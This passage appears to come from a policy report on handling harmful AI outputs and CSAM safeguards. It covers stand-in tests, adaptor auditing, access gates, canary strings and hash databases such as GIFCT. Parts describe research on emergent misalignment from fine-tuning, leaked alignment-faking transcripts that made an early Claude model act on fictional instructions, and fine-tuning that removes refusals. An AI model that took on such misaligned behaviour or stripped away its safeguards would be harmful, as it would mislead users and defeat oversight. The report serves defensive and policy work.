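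In the main experiment, some of the children left in the filtered data may have been wearing glasses, so the models may not have had to combine the two. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment on photographs of celebrities. They trained models on blond people without glasses and on people with glasses who weren't blond. The models still produced blond people wearing glasses, though rarely. The share rose from about 0.1% with 750 training pictures of people with glasses to 1.5% with 1,000.

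A similar experiment with black hair used a different way of requesting the images, and the model produced the combination more than 25% of the time after training on only 250 pictures of people with glasses. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable because the hair colour changed, but the difference in results is large enough to matter. A tester who tries only the obvious requests can badly underestimate what a model can do.

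These studies provide much better evidence that a safeguard fails than that one works. If a filter can't stop a model from drawing children in glasses, there is good reason to doubt that it would stop worse combinations, but a developer whose filter passes that test still doesn't know whether it would stop CSAM. Mai and colleagues say results might not carry over because a model may represent the illegal content differently from the stand-in, and because offenders may adapt models in ways that tests with the stand-in don't reproduce.

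### Auditing a model without generating images

Offenders often use a general-purpose image generator with an adaptor, a small add-on file that specialises the model. The usual type is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Websites that host adaptors need to recognise those made for CSAM, but can't lawfully run them to see what they produce.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to do this called Gaussian probing:

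1. The auditor combines the adaptor with the image generator it modifies and gives them random noise instead of a prompt.
2. The model processes the noise in stages, as it would when making a picture. The auditor records the activity in some of its internal layers but never turns the result into an image.
3. The auditor repeats this with fresh noise and averages the records, which gives one list of numbers for each adaptor.
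4. A classifier compares the list with those of adaptors whose purpose is already known, and labels the new one as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

The researchers tested the method on 126 adaptors for producing CSAM and about 1,000 from CivitAI, a public site for sharing image models. The method recognised all 126. The last column of the table, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score one time in 20.

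| Image generator | CSAM adaptors tested | CSAM adaptors recognised | Miss rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

Even these limits assume that the adaptors in the sample resemble those that offenders will upload. In MIT's announcement of the work, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe says the method identified CSAM adaptors with 100% accuracy. That figure is the share of CSAM adaptors it caught, not the share of its alarms that were right. It wrongly labelled 4.21% of the ordinary FLUX adaptors as CSAM, and under 1% of the ordinary adaptors for the other two generators. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors, though some of those may not be mistakes, since their makers could have used CSAM in training.

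Suppose a site receives 100,000 adaptors, of which 10 are for CSAM. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method would flag about 1,010 adaptors, only 10 of them correctly. The flags could still be very useful, because the site could hold back those files while it checks who uploaded them and how they were described. But it shouldn't ban or report an uploader because of a flag alone. The researchers don't claim that the method would be nearly perfect in real use.

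Gaussian probing seems hard to fool with superficial changes. In a test with lawful adaptors, the researchers removed one trace of how each had been trained without changing what it did. On a score where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guessing, Gaussian probing went from 0.924 to 0.943, while a simpler classifier based directly on the adaptors' weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832. The test covered only one kind of disguise, and the researchers ask anyone who finds a weakness to tell them privately so they can fix it before publication.

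UK AISI has had better results from analysing the weights. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) derives a compact fingerprint from the strongest change that an adaptor makes, without running the model. The fingerprint showed what an adaptor had learned, even across different image generators and after rescaling and added noise. This method may take less compute and be legally safer than Gaussian probing, but the evidence for it is less direct because the paper used the age of people in ordinary pictures as a stand-in for CSAM.

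Legal questions remain even when nobody generates a picture. Mai and colleagues point out that US Justice Department guidance treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. Gaussian probing keeps only averages, which probably don't qualify, but a site should take legal advice about the intermediate data. They also ask whether a model's weights could count as convertible data, in which case merely holding a suspect adaptor could be an offence. Unlike a zip file, a model usually doesn't contain a particular picture that anyone can recover. In one study they cite, researchers checked 350,000 of the most duplicated training pictures and found only 109 near copies.

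The main limit of both methods is that they detect only signs that someone specialised a model for CSAM. A general-purpose generator may be able to produce it without that specialisation, and a user may combine several components that each look harmless. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave the testing of general-purpose models to future work. For now, their method can help a hosting site decide which adaptors to remove, but it can't show a developer whether a new model is safe to release.

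### Testing through authorised partners

Thorn builds tools for detecting CSAM but depends on other organisations to store and review it. David Rust-Smith, a machine-learning engineer there, told Mithani that if one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from an authorised partner. Ordinary software teams can examine an error, change the model and try again within minutes. Thorn would also do more red teaming if the law were clearer about which parts of that work are risky.

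Kale and colleagues also note that legal authority and technical skill often belong to different organisations. Under US law, hotlines such as NCMEC may hold CSAM, train software on it and give other organisations limited, secure access. They may not generate it, so they can't test what an image generator can produce. Law enforcement agencies may generate it, but they often lack the money or expertise. The developers who best understand the models generally aren't allowed to hold or generate CSAM.

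Partnerships can still produce results. In the MIT audit, Suriyakumar and colleagues never possessed the CSAM adaptors, which stayed with authorised organisations. But limited computing power and the security arrangements meant they used only 4 samples of random noise per adaptor for FLUX, the largest of the three generators, instead of the 512 they used for the other two. They also withheld where the adaptors came from and how they had been verified. This secrecy makes sense, since those details could lead offenders to the files, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test or judging whether the adaptors were typical.

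Partners are well suited to checking a finished classifier but much less suited to red teaming, in which each attempt depends on the result of the last. A developer also changes a model many times before release, and might have to wait for a partner after every change. Using partners would work better if they could run automated tests on their own machines and return the results the same day.

### What the substitutes can't show

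Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems in preventing AI-generated CSAM, and say that restrictions on evaluation make 10 of them harder. Some could yield to work with stand-ins, such as designing models that can't combine two particular concepts. Others need evidence that a stand-in can't supply:

- **Removing a capability.** Developers can try to make a trained model forget a concept, but existing methods offer only probable success and people can sometimes get around them. Without a direct test, the developer can't tell whether the model has really lost the ability to produce CSAM.
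- **Detecting harmful requests.** Testers can invent prompts, but these may not resemble what offenders write.
- **Protecting photographs.** Some tools make invisible changes to a picture so that AI software can't edit it properly. To learn whether they protect children from sexualised edits, someone would have to attempt such an edit.
- **Comparing developers.** There is no standard assessment for CSAM, so a claim that one model is safer than another is nearly impossible to check.

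Advice from UK AISI and Thorn now points towards combining stand-ins with limited tests on real material. Mai and colleagues suggest that researchers develop their tests on stand-ins and that organisations with authority under section 111 repeat them on real material. This would show which stand-ins give reliable answers. Other researchers could then use those without special permission, which could reduce the need for further authorised tests. Kale and colleagues, two of whom lead work at Carnegie Mellon and Thorn, similarly advise developers to seek limited, secure access through hotlines and law enforcement.

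Testers would also need somewhere to send their findings. Computer security has organisations that pass reports of a flaw to the people who can fix it, but Mai and colleagues know of none for the misuse of generative AI. They add that telling the operator of a "nudify" service, which makes sexual images from ordinary photographs, could backfire because the operator profits from the capability that the researchers want removed.

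How much new CSAM testing would create depends partly on how testers design the test. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than one in 1,000 hostile prompts gets an illegal image out of its finished product. If 3,000 representative prompts produce none, the developer can be about 95% confident of this, and the test has created no illegal images. If one appears, the tester can stop, and the developer can fix the fault before anyone tries again. Measuring how much a safeguard reduces the failure rate would require more images, so an authorisation could set a maximum.

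Regulators could also set conditions that limit the harm. They could forbid testers to use a real child's photograph or name, although a model might still reproduce a face from its training data. They could require testers to work on an isolated computer, screen images automatically so that fewer people see them, and record every prompt. They could also require testers to delete each image once a hotline or the police have confirmed the verdict.

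Keeping the images is much harder to justify than generating them. The developer needs the number of attempts and failures and the prompts that caused the failures, and can rerun those prompts after changing the model. The main reason to keep an image would be to test a new classifier on it later. A hotline can already do that with material it lawfully holds, and it can add generated images to its collection when they come from real cases. A testing licence could therefore let a laboratory generate CSAM and hold it briefly, but prohibit it from building an archive.

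## Does open release add danger, and do access gates reduce it?

The law often leaves researchers to decide whether to publish or restrict harmful text. The choice depends largely on how much danger publication would add. A reader could act on one of the answers in a published collection, or someone could train a model on the collection. Web crawlers, which gather text for AI developers, could also copy it into the training data of later models without anyone intending it.

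Most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions, because no responsible team would run the most direct test, which would be to release a dangerous collection and measure what follows.

### Readers who use the answers

A published answer about a weapon adds danger only if its readers couldn't easily get equally good help elsewhere, and many could. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The security company ThreatDown describes freely available models labelled "guardrail-free". Someone with such a model can ask their own questions and follow up on the answers, which a fixed collection of answers doesn't allow.

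It is less clear how much even a model with few restrictions helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

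Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

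This study gave participants access to models, not a released dataset. A fixed set of the models' answers would probably have helped them less, because they could get roughly the same content from the models and also ask about anything they didn't understand. This inference is weaker for people with more training, who might know how to use a single missing detail, and for today's models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

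The trial also suggests that expert verdicts on the answers in a collection could add more danger than the answers themselves. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner than the others but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate. They had plenty of answers but no reliable way to tell which were right. If the red team published its 600 answers about weapons and cyberattacks with an expert's verdict on each, it would give readers a reliable way to tell.

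*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, usually one each. This design can show whether a model helps beginners with problems on a screen, but not whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

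To settle the question, researchers would have to give every participant access to the internet and an open-weight model, and also give half of them a collection of expert-checked answers. Neither study did this, but researchers could do it safely with harmless laboratory tasks like those in the trial.

The added danger also depends on which model wrote the answers. If the red team tested a model that anyone can download, its collection contains little that readers couldn't generate themselves. Answers from an unreleased model may contain help that no public model can give. Once open-weight models can give the same help, releasing these answers would add less danger, so delaying release by a year or so could remove much of the added danger, even though the answers would be just as harmful.

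Both studies were about biology. Using propaganda or abusive messages takes no laboratory skill, and someone could repost them unchanged. But current models can write new ones at almost no cost, so publishing 150 of them probably adds little to the supply.

### Training a model on harmful outputs

Someone could also use the collection to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They might do this to stop the model from refusing requests, or to teach it facts it doesn't know.

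Someone who wanted to stop a model from refusing would hardly need harmful data. The small models that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful answers stopped refusing sooner in later training, but harmless data can weaken safeguards too. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text. Restricting access to harmful answers therefore does little to protect the safeguards of open-weight models.

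Teaching a model new facts takes far more data. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from a body of training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then fine-tuned these models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects, totaling 305 million tokens over two passes. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. If the red team's 600 answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would amount to about 0.4% of the text in those documents.

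Quality matters as well as volume, however. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data rather than computing power. The documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless subjects related to biological weapons. An expert-checked collection of dangerous answers could cost more to make, and publishing it would give attackers that work for free. This is a reasonable argument for an access gate, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data affects what a model learns from it.

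Fine-tuning can also do unintended damage. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this with insecure code, among other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, which reduced the misaligned share to between 21% and 24%.

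This is direct evidence that training on bad examples can harm a model, and it complicates sorting outputs by what a reader could do with them. Poor investment advice would fall in one of the lowest tiers, but training on it can still damage a model badly.

A developer might also miss the damage. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question normally and another very badly. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a dataset's owner can't rule it out by testing one model.

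Small amounts of bad data may be even harder to notice. *CANARY* (2026) fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it harmful. In the main tests, on a half-billion-parameter model, a method that examined the model's internal activity detected the contamination perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that examined the model's answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. An internal trace at 1% doesn't show that the model would give harmful advice, but it does mean that normal-looking answers are weak evidence of clean data.

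In all these experiments, someone chose to train on the bad examples. A person who wants a misaligned model can easily write or generate similar examples, so an access gate mainly protects people who might use the data carelessly. A clear label on the dataset would protect many of them too.

### Crawlers and the training of later models

There is direct evidence that published research outputs can affect a later model. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a fictional story about its own training. In the story, Anthropic had partnered with a factory-farming company called Jones Foods and wanted Claude to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. The researchers released their transcripts, and about 150,000 of them ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learned. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, an early version sometimes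 treated the story as real and referred to instructions about Jones Foods that nobody had given it.

The transcripts had entered the training data without the system prompts that set up the story. Anthropic thinks their large number and distinctive format also contributed to the behaviour. It trained the model on corrected responses, which largely but not completely removed the behaviour. Anthropic could also no longer rely on evaluations related to the experiment.

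Anthropic ran several small experiments and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have changed the model's behaviour more broadly. But the comparison it describes used already corrected versions of the model. Turner points out in *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* that the transcripts could have made the model less aligned before the correction.

The effect seems to have faded in later models. According to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes mentioned the fictional instructions but never followed them. The final version mentioned them much more rarely, although the company had made no specific correction. Its internal activity still showed that it connected such prompts with the experiment.

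The transcripts were not a collection of dangerous answers, and they outnumbered the red team's outputs 15 to 1. The case is still a good reason to publish outputs with the instructions that produced them, in a format developers can recognise.

Text about badly behaved AI can have a broader effect if there is enough of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Models trained on more synthetic documents about misaligned AI behaved noticeably worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

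A transcript in which a chatbot helps plan an attack also portrays a badly behaved AI, so by analogy, a large published collection of such transcripts might have a similar effect. However, Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of documents portraying badly behaved AI, whereas one published dataset would be a tiny part of a developer's training text.

### Filtering the training data

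Developers can also remove hazardous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of the text passed this check, and a small classifier could then review the rest. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining set. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

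The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. But they did well if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A published answer can therefore still help someone whose model can search the web, even if every developer filters its training data perfectly.

The experiment shows that removing a whole subject from training data works, but it doesn't show that adding one small dataset does harm. It also covers only factual knowledge. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be abusive doesn't depend on any particular ones. If so, keeping the red team's insults and threats out of training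 data would achieve much less than keeping its weapons answers out.

### Canary strings

A dataset's owner can ask developers to leave it out of training by adding a canary string, a long, unique code that a crawler or data filter can look for. Researchers introduced these strings for benchmarks in 2022, because a model that has seen the questions in training may have memorized the answers. After the Jones Foods case, Anthropic said it would add canary strings to its published transcripts.

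Canary strings work only if developers look for them and remove the files that contain them. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that could reproduce such a string, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that the string was in their training data, though it may have come from a page that discussed it rather than from a benchmark. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string. It looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers the stronger method. That may be true for benchmarks, but the method would probably miss a collection of harmful outputs that nobody uses as a benchmark.

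A canary string can also reveal a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has the same string in its public files and its unpublished questions. If a model reproduces the string and the model's developers never had access to the public files, the maintainers conclude that the private questions have leaked. A different string in the private files would be safer, because a public string can reach a model in many ways. An owner could also give each approved user a copy with its own string, though users could delete it.

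Paraphrased copies are harder to control. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and found many items that meant the same as benchmark questions, even though the model's developers had tried to remove such material. If someone paraphrases a harmful answer on a blog, the paraphrase won't include the canary string.

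Blocking crawlers is more reliable than asking developers to discard what the crawlers collect. Turner and colleagues built a free tool that puts a dataset on a download page with a check for automated visitors, a canary string and terms of use. It takes less than half an hour to set up. Turner warns that sophisticated scrapers can get past the check for a tiny fee.

### Whether gates hold

Even a weak gate can stop a crawler that doesn't log in. A gate that admits users automatically, like the one on the deepfake dataset described in *SynthForensics* (2026), does much less to stop a person. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for tools that supervise AI models, also keeps its collection of harmful model responses behind a Hugging Face gate.

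A gate also can't control what users do with their copies. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, note that anyone with access to a gated dataset can re-upload it publicly. They tested three of Perplexity's AI search agents on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. For 80 to 86 of the questions, about 3.4%, the agents found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. Some of these copies were ungated uploads by other users that included the answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, the agents' accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% across the study's three benchmarks.

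The 3.4% measures how often the agents came across a copy, not how often gates fail. A single ungated copy can expose the whole benchmark. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, but a person who wanted the files could have searched the site directly.

A gate's protection depends heavily on how many people it admits. If each approved user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the files, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak among 10 users is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. With 200 users, it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any small risk. Manual approval therefore protects the files both by keeping out some risky applicants and by keeping the number of copies low. Methods that leave the material with the owner avoid most of this risk.

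People also publish sensitive text by accident. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, which found 221,303 working passwords and keys in 6,003 datasets. A researcher could leak harmful outputs the same way by uploading a project folder without checking it. The evidence that gated collections of harmful outputs leak is still indirect, though, because it comes from exam questions and passwords.

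### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

An owner can make gated material public later, but can't take back a public release. The best evidence comes from two datasets of real people, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, for face recognition, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, for tracking people across several cameras. Both disappeared from their official sites in April 2019 after critics raised ethical concerns. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked for surviving copies and examined a sample of about 20% of the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative of it.

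| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on two public sites | No copies found |
| Derived datasets with original images still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the samples were typical, researchers used one dataset or its derivatives about 270 times and the other about 365 times in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or data derived from it, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. It called the removal a cosmetic response.

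That is a little too harsh, since Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original DukeMTMC files. Neither owner had clearly told researchers to stop using the data, and a plain notice might have discouraged some of them. Licences didn't help much. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it included that restriction. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) recommends that owners of sensitive data consider reviewing each request.

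NudeNet, a nudity-detection dataset that contained images of known abuse victims, shows that illegal images can persist in the same way. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the dataset's images, about one in 1,000, were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. The Centre didn't look for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

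The dataset had been available on a file-sharing site since June 2019, and the site removed the identified images only after the charity sent a notice. The charity reviewed 50 of the academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the detector trained on them. Removing the files from one site doesn't delete the copies researchers had already downloaded.

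Even a simple access gate would have produced a list of people to warn, though it would not have detected the abuse images or made it lawful to share them.

### What gates cost

Gates can delay or stop useful research, as the slow NIH committees show, and one dataset's restrictions can carry over to others that reuse its content. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, includes some images from a dataset available only under an agreement. The researchers can publish their own labels for those images but not the images, so anyone who wants to run the full benchmark has to apply to that dataset's owners. If the owners refuse or stop answering, no new researchers can run the full benchmark.

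Withholding material also makes some results harder to check. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text their filter removed. Outsiders can test the models, but they have to run the filter again to see what it took out. Results that depend on withheld harmful outputs can be even harder to check, because outsiders can't simply regenerate those outputs.

An access gate doesn't always prevent good research. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter and attacked the filtered models using biology documents from a dataset that requires users to apply for access. But papers like theirs come from successful applicants, so the literature doesn't show how many people were refused access or never applied. None of the dataset papers discussed here reports how many requests its owners refused or how long applicants waited, so we don't know how much research the gates prevent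 or delay.

A gate that only requires users to log in and accept terms takes a minute to pass and keeps out simple crawlers, so it is easy to justify for almost any collection of harmful outputs. Manual approval takes applicants longer, and is justified only if the material would give a reader or a model something that isn't already freely available.

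## Who checks the closed databases and their gatekeepers?

Keeping harmful material away from the public also makes it harder for the public to check the people who control it. GIFCT reports how many hashes its database holds, but readers can't look up what any of them represents. Even a member company can't tell whether another member labelled a film correctly unless a copy turns up on its own service. If the label is wrong, several companies may repeat the same mistake. A custodian can also refuse researchers' requests for harmful outputs, and nobody else may ever learn why.

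### How one mistake reaches several companies

Suppose a human-rights group makes a film about a massacre and includes a minute of the attackers' own footage as evidence.

1. The group uploads the film to company A, a GIFCT member. A moderator mistakes it for propaganda, removes it and adds its hash to the database with the label for glorifying terrorist acts.
2. GIFCT can't compare the label with the film, because it doesn't store films.
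3. The group uploads the film to company B, whose software finds the match and alerts a reviewer. A reviewer who watches the whole film will probably see that it is evidence. One who has 30 seconds, and sees that a larger company has already made a decision, may not.
4. Company B removes the film and perhaps suspends the group's account. Companies C and D do the same.
5. If reviewers at B and C record that they agree with the label, the reviewer at D sees three companies in agreement, though all of them may be relying on the first moderator's impression.

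Human review is the earliest chance to stop the mistake from spreading. If the film reaches ten companies and each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of noticing the mistake, an average of two companies will wrongly remove the film. The chance that at least one removes it is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Reviewers who defer to the label will do worse, and companies that remove every match automatically will all repeat the mistake.

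It isn't clear how carefully small companies review matches. GIFCT commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) reports a fear that small companies would apply hashes, mostly from a few large companies, without looking at the content. People familiar with small companies told BSR that these companies often do look, because they can't automate moderation and have to review content by hand. But Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion about human rights, warns that small platforms have less capacity for review. Neither source gives figures.

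A reviewer who notices the mistake can also dispute the label, which warns the other members and may persuade company A to withdraw the hash. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) shows that this rarely happens. About 45,000 of the database's 2.4 million hashes had comments from members other than the one that added them. These members disagreed with the labels on 5% of the 45,000, or about 2,250, and questioned whether the content belonged in the database for fewer than 0.01%, or at most four. The hashes with comments aren't a random sample, so the rate of disagreement across the whole database could be different.

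Finally, the human-rights group can appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reports that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't provide the content it needs to review their decisions. It now rules for the user by default when a platform withholds the original content (*Transparency Report*, 2025). A default ruling may help the user, but it gives company A no reason to correct the label, since nobody has examined the film.

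Even a successful appeal to company B restores the film only there, unless B's staff also dispute the hash. The group can't easily raise the error at its source, because GIFCT refers questions about specific content to its members, according to GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022). The group may not even know that a hash led to the removal.

Mistakes can also involve content that has nothing to do with terrorism. The Final Boss' *Inside the Decline of GIFCT*, a newsletter article, reports that one hash wrongly flagged thousands of copies of a Rick Astley music video. A newsletter is weak evidence, but the story is plausible because hashing the wrong file flags every copy of it.

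### Criticism of GIFCT and its response

Some critics think GIFCT's members do too little. Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* objects that members don't have to report a match, act on it or agree on what to prohibit. It also complains that GIFCT advertised the growth of the database, then at 200,000 hashes, without showing how much terrorist content the hashes had helped to remove. Civil-liberties groups worry that members will remove too much. In a letter published by APC, they told the founding companies that they were deeply sceptical of a shared hash database. Just Security criticised GIFCT's opaque decisions and found its first transparency report inadequate.

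The Counter Extremism Project sees the freedom to ignore a match as a weakness, but that freedom also allows company B to leave the human-rights film online. Both groups of critics would benefit if GIFCT published how many matches its hashes produced, how many removals followed and how many of those removals the companies later reversed. Outsiders could then judge both GIFCT's usefulness and its errors.

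BSR recommended that GIFCT work with outside groups to develop measures of how members use the database. GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) put this off for further consideration in 2023. GIFCT's report on 2025 still counts hashes and labels, but not matches or removals. GIFCT can't supply all of the missing figures itself. Large companies told BSR that they treat the database mainly as a source of tips, while small companies rely on it much more, so each member would have to report on its own use.

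Members' definitions of terrorism also differ. BSR advised GIFCT not to write a single definition, because companies work in different settings and governments should define terrorism. It recommended a narrow common understanding based on behaviour rather than membership of particular groups. GIFCT's taxonomy now largely follows this approach and is meant to cover only severe content that members broadly agree on. This reduces disagreement about what belongs in the database, but members can still treat the same film differently.

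The criticism about bias concerns which groups the database covers. GIFCT began with the UN's list for al-Qaida and ISIL, so it left out most far-right attackers. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that the manifestos of the men who attacked mosques in Christchurch and a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, did not qualify, although they were widely recognised as terrorist propaganda. BSR warned that a database built this way could discriminate against Muslims, whose lawful posts companies were already more likely to remove by mistake. GIFCT later added such manifestos, explaining that these attackers rarely belong to a known terrorist organisation, so a list of organisations would miss them (GIFCT, 2022).

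The wider criteria have changed the database. At the end of 2025, 169,310 hashes had labels for the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle. That was 56% of all hashes labelled with a particular attack, but about 7% of the whole database. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest still mostly concerns Islamist groups. GIFCT introduced voluntary labels for ideology, such as "white supremacy" and "Islamist extremism", but members had applied them to 7% of hashes by the end of 2023, and its next two annual reports don't break down the hashes by ideology.

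Critics also questioned GIFCT's independence. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* pointed out that members funded GIFCT and employees of the founding companies governed it, so it might not have the power or incentive to challenge them. GIFCT has since taken over management of the database from Meta, and Discord and Twitch won election to its board for 2026. Both are member companies, so their seats give smaller companies more influence but don't give outsiders a vote.

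The most direct response to concerns about accuracy was a 2024 review by START, a US research consortium that studies terrorism. According to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025), START held sessions with member companies and experts from six government and civil-society organisations, then reported on the database, its criteria and how members used it. In February 2025, GIFCT (2025) said it would implement START's recommendations on transparency and accuracy throughout the year.

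It is hard to tell which recommendations GIFCT carried out, because its report on 2025 doesn't list them in its account of the database. The share of hashes that members had commented on stayed at about 2% from 2023 to 2025. For 2026, GIFCT planned a group on audio analysis, sharing web addresses and mapping users' journeys. Work on these topics could make the database more useful, but it mainly concerns new kinds of signals and wouldn't show how many existing labels are wrong.

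A reviewer could estimate how many of the database's labels are wrong without publishing any terrorist content. BSR found near-consensus among the people it consulted that a third party should review the database. Because GIFCT doesn't hold the original files, the reviewer would have to visit the member companies, draw a random sample of hashes and compare each label with its file. If 20 labels in a sample of 400 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. The reviewer should count hashes separately if members have deleted the files.

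### What BSR recommended for Lantern

Mistakes in Lantern can be more serious, because its signals can identify people. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* recommends several safeguards:

- a process for checking the quality and relevance of signals
- expert review, or at least a checklist, before a company uploads a high-risk signal
- technical barriers to downloading signals in bulk
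- time limits on storing personal data
- an advisory board with expertise in human rights and children's rights

BSR also advised the Tech Coalition to look into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers once the programme was more mature. It recognised that openness could help offenders learn how to manipulate the system and might lead governments to press companies for information about users. BSR therefore suggested sharing some findings publicly and others only with a selected group.

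Participating companies go through vetting and must investigate a signal before they act on it. But Tech Coalition guidance bars researchers, non-profits, governments and police forces. The guidance doesn't describe a separate arrangement for auditors, though it doesn't rule one out.

Lantern now has 35 participating companies. The Tech Coalition reports that from 2023 to 2025 they shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 enforcement actions. These totals don't show how many signals were wrong or how many people successfully appealed. Comparing the totals doesn't give the error rate either, because a correct signal may lead to no action if the offender has no account on other services.

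An auditor could take a random sample of account signals and ask the companies that shared them for the supporting evidence. In CSAM cases, a hotline or the police would have to examine the images, but the auditor could still check whether someone had reviewed the account before the company shared the signal and whether the user had won an appeal.

GIFCT doesn't admit researchers to its database either, but it has looked for ways to work with them. According to TASM's *Panels and Abstracts* (2024), GIFCT ran a conference workshop on turning researchers' collections of terrorist content into signals for companies. This would let researchers contribute to the database, but not check what others had added.

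Making these systems too cautious could also lead companies to stop using them. One participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not sharing signals probably carried greater risks to human rights than sharing them, particularly for children. This is a good reason to keep the databases, but their error rates should still be measured.

### Privacy limits on sharing signals

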